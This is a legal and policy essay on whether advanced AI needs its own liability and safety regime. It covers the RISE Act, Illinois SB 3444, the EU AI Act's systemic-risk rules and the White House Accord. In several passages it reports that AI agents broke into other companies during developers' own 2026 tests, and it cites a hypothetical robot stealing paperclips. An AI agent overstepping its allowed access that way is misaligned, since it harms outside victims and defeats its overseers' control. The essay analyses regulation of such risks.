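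*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, 2025) says the bill does not create blanket immunity and stresses that professionals must still check the AI's output. Disclosure could help them do so. For example, if the company publishes that version 2 misses 20% of tumours touching the chest wall, a radiologist knows to check that area more carefully.

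But the bill sets no limit on that miss rate. A company that honestly published a poor result would normally be immune, and the patient would have to sue the radiologist or hospital. If they had used the program with reasonable care, she might recover nothing. The bill would also override state claims, so a company with only a 510(k) could gain much of the protection that *Riegel* reserves for devices with premarket approval. It would get this protection for publishing documents rather than passing a thorough review, which seems bad for patients.

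Illinois lawmakers considered a similar exchange for disasters. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that SB 3444 would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability if they published a safety plan and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protection would cover harm such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, objected that developers would get nearly complete protection for meeting a very weak requirement. Experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass.

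PolicySoup's bill tracker, *S. 2081 (119th)*, lists the RISE Act as still in committee. The bill faces the same January deadline as the AI LEAD Act. The next Congress may move in the other direction. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats, who take control of both houses in January, are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI systems. Unless such a law specifies how passing a test affects liability, judges will have to decide whether passing blocks state claims, as they did for pacemakers and catheters.

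## Whether advanced AI needs a class of its own: the arguments tested

Courts and certifiers usually examine one product at a time, such as a scan program or a car. That approach doesn't work well for the most advanced AI models, because thousands of companies can build products on the same model, and its developer may run it for months before selling it to anyone. Lawmakers have to decide whether such models need their own rules.

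Those who prefer to rely on existing law start from four premises:

1. AI causes harm in particular uses, such as reading scans or driving cars.
2. The regulators of each sector know those uses best.
3. A legal definition of AI soon goes out of date.
4. A second set of rules costs money without making anyone safer.

### What "normal technology" means for the law

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known defence of the view that AI is ordinary technology. In the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society over decades, because companies and institutions adopt new tools slowly.

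They think regulators are right to concentrate on how people use AI rather than on how companies develop it. They want sector rules to deal with companies that neglect safety because of competition, as the rules for driverless cars did. They oppose both licences for building powerful models and bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

They still support regulating AI through transparency requirements for developers, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They count electricity as a normal technology even though it has its own safety codes and regulators, so "normal" in their sense doesn't mean "ordinary software". A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, adds that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

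The two returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider an intervention more extraordinary, and so harder to justify, if it restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on releasing a model, for example, burdens its developer for what criminals might do with it. They also think a ban would gain only a few months, because open-weight models are close behind the best ones. They would rather work on defending hospitals, schools and power grids.

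The argument about responsibility applies to misuse. When a developer's own agent breaks into another company, the developer is directly involved, so a rule on how the developer runs its tests is much easier to justify.

### Harm in particular uses

Whether an AI output is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model that writes a persuasive email, which could be for a shop or a fraudster. They conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, for example in email filters and browsers.

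The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are the best evidence against this premise. They happened during the developers' own tests, when there was no customer or use for a sector regulator to oversee. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected testing to stop dangerous systems. In their example, if a robot stole paperclips because someone told it to hurry, its owners would shut it down and redesign it rather than give it important work. Testing can do this safely only if the tests are harmless, and a test isn't harmless if the agent can reach the internet. The objection therefore holds for capable agents, although the reported damage was small and most harm from AI still depends on how people use it.

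Sector knowledge is valuable. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors use to treat sepsis. Someone who knows how a ward works has a good chance of noticing that mistake. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that American agencies were applying sector rules to predictive systems in employment, credit and housing years before ChatGPT.

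But some uses have no experienced regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite social media, where it is hard to prove what caused a harm and authorities were slow to act. A general chatbot may suggest a drug dose, explain a tax rule and write code, and no single agency covers all three. Sector regulators are the right choice for the scan program, but they can't cover everything a general model does.

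### Definitions that date

The argument against writing a special law for each technology is older than modern AI. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, argued that a course on "the law of the horse" would teach students less than courses on property and torts, even though people buy horses, race them and get kicked by them. He expected his knowledge of computer networks to be out of date within five years, so he saw no point in tailoring the law to them. He wanted lawmakers to develop sound general rules and then apply them to the internet.

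The history of the AI Act partly supports him. The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during negotiations. The Act now presumes that a model has especially powerful capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less training, or to let a finished model calculate longer before it answers, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

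General law goes out of date too. The word "movable" in the 1985 Directive left the status of software in doubt for almost four decades. Easterbrook also made exceptions, such as the new property rights he wanted in internet domain names. Because lawmakers are likely to make mistakes, he advised them to begin with rules that are easy to reverse. The AI Act follows that advice in one respect, by letting the Commission change the training threshold without a new law.

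Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that the internet could teach lawyers something general. A ban on selling pornography to children works reasonably well in shops because a shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, but a website's operator can't. Lawmakers could accept that as fixed or push developers to change the code. Lessig concluded that code constrains people's behaviour alongside law, social norms and prices, and that governments can regulate by changing it.

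Lessig's point also applies to AI. A neural network doesn't produce a reliable explanation of how it reaches its outputs, but a law can require its developer to log everything an agent does. Lessig was defending the study of internet law rather than a separate statute, so his reply doesn't prove that AI needs its own class, but it does show that lawmakers have to understand a technology well enough to know which of its features they can change. The risk that definitions will become outdated is a good reason to keep them narrow and easy to update, but it hardly justifies having none.

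### The cost of double regulation

Device makers are right to complain about cost where two laws require the same analysis. Since the 2026 amendment, however, the Commission can limit such duplicate duties and leave the rest of the AI Act in place.

The premise is even weaker as an argument against duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Device law requires the seller of version 3 to test how well the program finds tumours, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether the underlying model can break into computers. A duty to test for that would cost money, but it wouldn't duplicate an existing duty.

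### The case for a separate class

The opposite case has five premises:

1. General-purpose models have no single intended purpose.
2. Some dangers arise during development, before anyone sells anything.
3. One flawed model can fail in many products at once.
4. No sector regulator sees all of those products.
5. No developer could pay for a catastrophe, so liability deters too little.

The lack of an intended purpose matters less once a company has built a product on the model. The seller of version 3 has stated a purpose and can test the finished program on chest scans, but it can't inspect the training data or prevent an update. Lawmakers can also write rules that don't depend on purpose. The 2026 amendment bans AI systems made to create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to recital 12, the ban also covers systems made for other purposes if such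 images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. An image generator with no stated purpose can therefore fall under the ban. This approach works for a harm that lawmakers can describe precisely, but would be hard to extend to dangers nobody has listed.

For dangers during development, critics of a separate class can point to hacking and negligence laws, which apply whether or not a company has sold anything. Those laws mostly take effect after the damage is done. By contrast, EU law requires a laboratory to assess the risk, choose matching containment and notify the authorities before it first does research on genetically modified microbes, even if it will never sell a product. This is a useful precedent for AI, and it covers a small class of activities rather than all of biology.

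Shared flaws are dangerous because a hospital can't replace a failed program with a competitor's if both have failed for the same reason. Suppose 100 hospital products each run on a separate model, and each model independently has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. On average one product fails per year, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is below one in ten million. If all 100 run on the same model, the average is still one failure per year, but there is a 1% chance that all of them fail together.

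Ordinary software has this problem too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines in hospitals and airports. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the same danger as a reason to oppose licensing, arguing that a market with few licensed developers would make shared flaws more common. The danger is real, but it supports rules for any widely used component rather than a separate class for AI.

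When each regulator oversees one sector, a fault that affects several sectors can go unnoticed. Suppose an update makes a model worse at reading numbers in tables. A hospital then reports a wrong dose, a bank a wrong credit limit and an airline a wrong cargo weight, and each regulator sees one odd mistake. If the three regulators shared their reports, they might find the cause without a new legal class, and Narayanan and Kapoor prefer several regulators to one. But somebody still has to compare the reports and be able to question the model's developer. That justifies a central office with powers to demand information, though it doesn't show that the office should certify models.

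### When a developer cannot pay

Strict liability encourages a company to prevent accidents by making it pay for them, but a company can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $0.5 billion, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. A safety measure that costs $2 billion a year and halves the chance would reduce society's expected loss by $5 billion a year but the developer's by only $0.25 billion, so a developer that cared only about money wouldn't pay for it.

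In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised the Illinois liability bill, starts from the problem that courts can't collect damages after a catastrophe. He would have them award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, earlier, in smaller cases where similar behaviour could have caused a far larger disaster. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop. He would also make developers carry insurance.

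In the example, $9.5 billion of the expected damage each year is beyond the developer's ability to pay. Suppose the same weakness in the model also has a 10% chance each year of causing a break-in that costs the victim $10 million. To make up the difference, the court would have to award

$9.5 billion / 0.1 = $95 billion

in punitive damages after such a break-in. If the safety measure halved both risks, it would now save the developer about $5 billion a year, so the developer would have a reason to pay for it.

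The award would be 9,500 times the victim's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the loss would be constitutional. Here, that multiple would allow at most about $90 million. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, which would exclude nearly everyone a catastrophe might harm. A statute that set out the formula in advance would give companies fair warning, but courts might still strike it down. Most European countries don't award punitive damages at all.

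The formula also needs an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such estimates are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $0.95 billion instead of $95 billion, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them.

A developer could also prevent the small break-ins without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil tries to avoid this by linking damages to how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk, but that requires another estimate. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe, no smaller case will have reached a court beforehand, although the fear of such a case might already have made the developer more careful.

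The objections almost rule out having American judges introduce punitive damages on this scale. They don't solve the judgment-proof problem, which is a strong reason for safety rules that apply before any harm occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nuclear power is a better comparison for AI accidents than nuclear weapons. Governments have long treated nuclear power as a class of its own, requiring operators to have a licence and insurance rather than relying on lawsuits alone. Whether AI needs similar treatment depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider speculative. If it does, the rules would need to cover only the developers of the most capable models.

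### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act already has a separate class for general-purpose AI models, with a subclass for those with systemic risk. Models in the subclass are powerful enough to seriously harm public health, safety or society as a whole, and the harm can spread through the many products built on them. A model normally enters the subclass if its training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission can add others.

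Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and tell the companies that build on it what it can and can't do, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They have to report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow it can show more easily that they comply. Its safety chapter requires signatories to examine four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer has to decide in advance how much risk it will accept. By the time it releases the model, it normally has to send the AI Office,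 the Commission's AI regulator, a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators should also test the model, with some exceptions.

The Code also regulates the company's organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. For cyberattacks, a board committee might oversee the risk, the head of the safeguards team might own it, a risk officer might monitor that team's work, and an auditor might check the whole arrangement. The people responsible also need enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements resemble the quality management system that a device maker must run.

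The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases.

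### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Jahangir's interview with Risto Uuk names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies that reportedly received them. Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out, but the Act's duties still apply to the company.

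Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, connects the AI Office's questioning of the two companies with the summer's break-ins. The office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen of the Commission said it was asking about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

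Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer could therefore argue that it has no duties under the Act for a model it is testing. The Commission could answer that developers must also assess risks that stem from development, and that tests run after a model goes on sale are part of that model's lifecycle.

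The Commission's argument seems good for a model already on sale but weak for one that its developer has never released. The EU's separate class may therefore fail to cover part of the danger that best justifies it. Jahangir mentions that scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use. Closing this gap would probably require an amendment that applies the duties to training or running a powerful model, whether or not anyone sells it.

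### The White House Accord

The United States has no comparable statute. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

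According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has since agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then. The auditors may therefore start work before there are any standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

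The Accord may become stronger. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the government may let the industry set up its own safety standards body. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is also considering binding rules. American consumer protection law can treat a broken public promise as deception, even if the promise was voluntary.

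### How this differs from certifying a product

| | Medical device certificate | EU rules for models with systemic risk | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One product for a stated use | A model's dangerous abilities, its safeguards and its security | A developer's safety controls |
| Examiner | A notified body | The developer, usually with outside evaluators under the Code; the AI Office can check | An auditor that the developer hires |
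| Timing | Before sale and regularly afterwards | Before release and throughout the model's life | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing |
| Power to stop a release | The product can't go on sale without a certificate | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |

Notified bodies also charge the companies they assess, but a state designates and supervises them and can withdraw their designation. This gives them more reason to report bad news than an auditor supervised only by its customer.

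The Commission can use the EU's seemingly strong powers over models only after it discovers a problem. A device maker needs outside approval before it sells anything, but a developer can release a model on its own judgment. A recall also works less well once the developer has published the model's weights, because people keep the copies they have downloaded.

A certificate for a general-purpose model would be hard to write. For software that detects tumours, an assessor can check how many a given version misses and decide whether that is acceptable. For a general-purpose model, the assessor would have to find out what people could make it do. A successful test attack proves that the model has a dangerous ability, but a failed one may mean only that the testers didn't find the right instructions. This is a good reason to be cautious about what a certificate guarantees, but the tests are still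 worth running because they can reveal dangers that the developer can reduce.

### Mixed designs

The two sides' premises are more compatible than they look. Sector regulators can judge finished products, while a central office examines the few models on which many products depend. Aviation already works somewhat like this. An engine has its own type certificate, and the aircraft maker must then show that the engine works safely in its aircraft. But an engine has only one job, so its certificate can give more assurance than any examination of a general model could.

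A mixed design changes nothing for versions 1 and 2 of the scan program, because neither uses a general-purpose model. For version 3, the model's developer would test for dangers that exist in any use, such as an ability to hack. The seller would test how well the finished program finds tumours, and a notified body would check that evidence. This division would spare the notified body from investigating cyberattacks and the AI Office from learning radiology.

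The EU has most of what this requires, but the exchange of information between the two levels is its weakest point. The seller needs advance notice of an update, along with test results that help it decide what to recheck. If several hospitals report that version 3 has started to miss tumours, the device authorities need to tell the AI Office, which can ask whether banks and airlines have noticed problems with the same model. Without rules for sharing this information, the seller and the model's developer could each skip a test because they assume the other has done it. The 2024 Directive gives them some reason to avoid this, because a patient can sue both if a defect in the model harms her.

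Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept much of this, since they list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers among the measures both camps agree on. They would object to a general licence for releasing models. A legislature could require a licence only for models that show a specified dangerous ability in testing, such as breaking into well-defended systems without human help. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards work before releasing the model or running it with internet access. Officials would have to update the test often and would need access to models before release, which the AI Act does not clearly give them.
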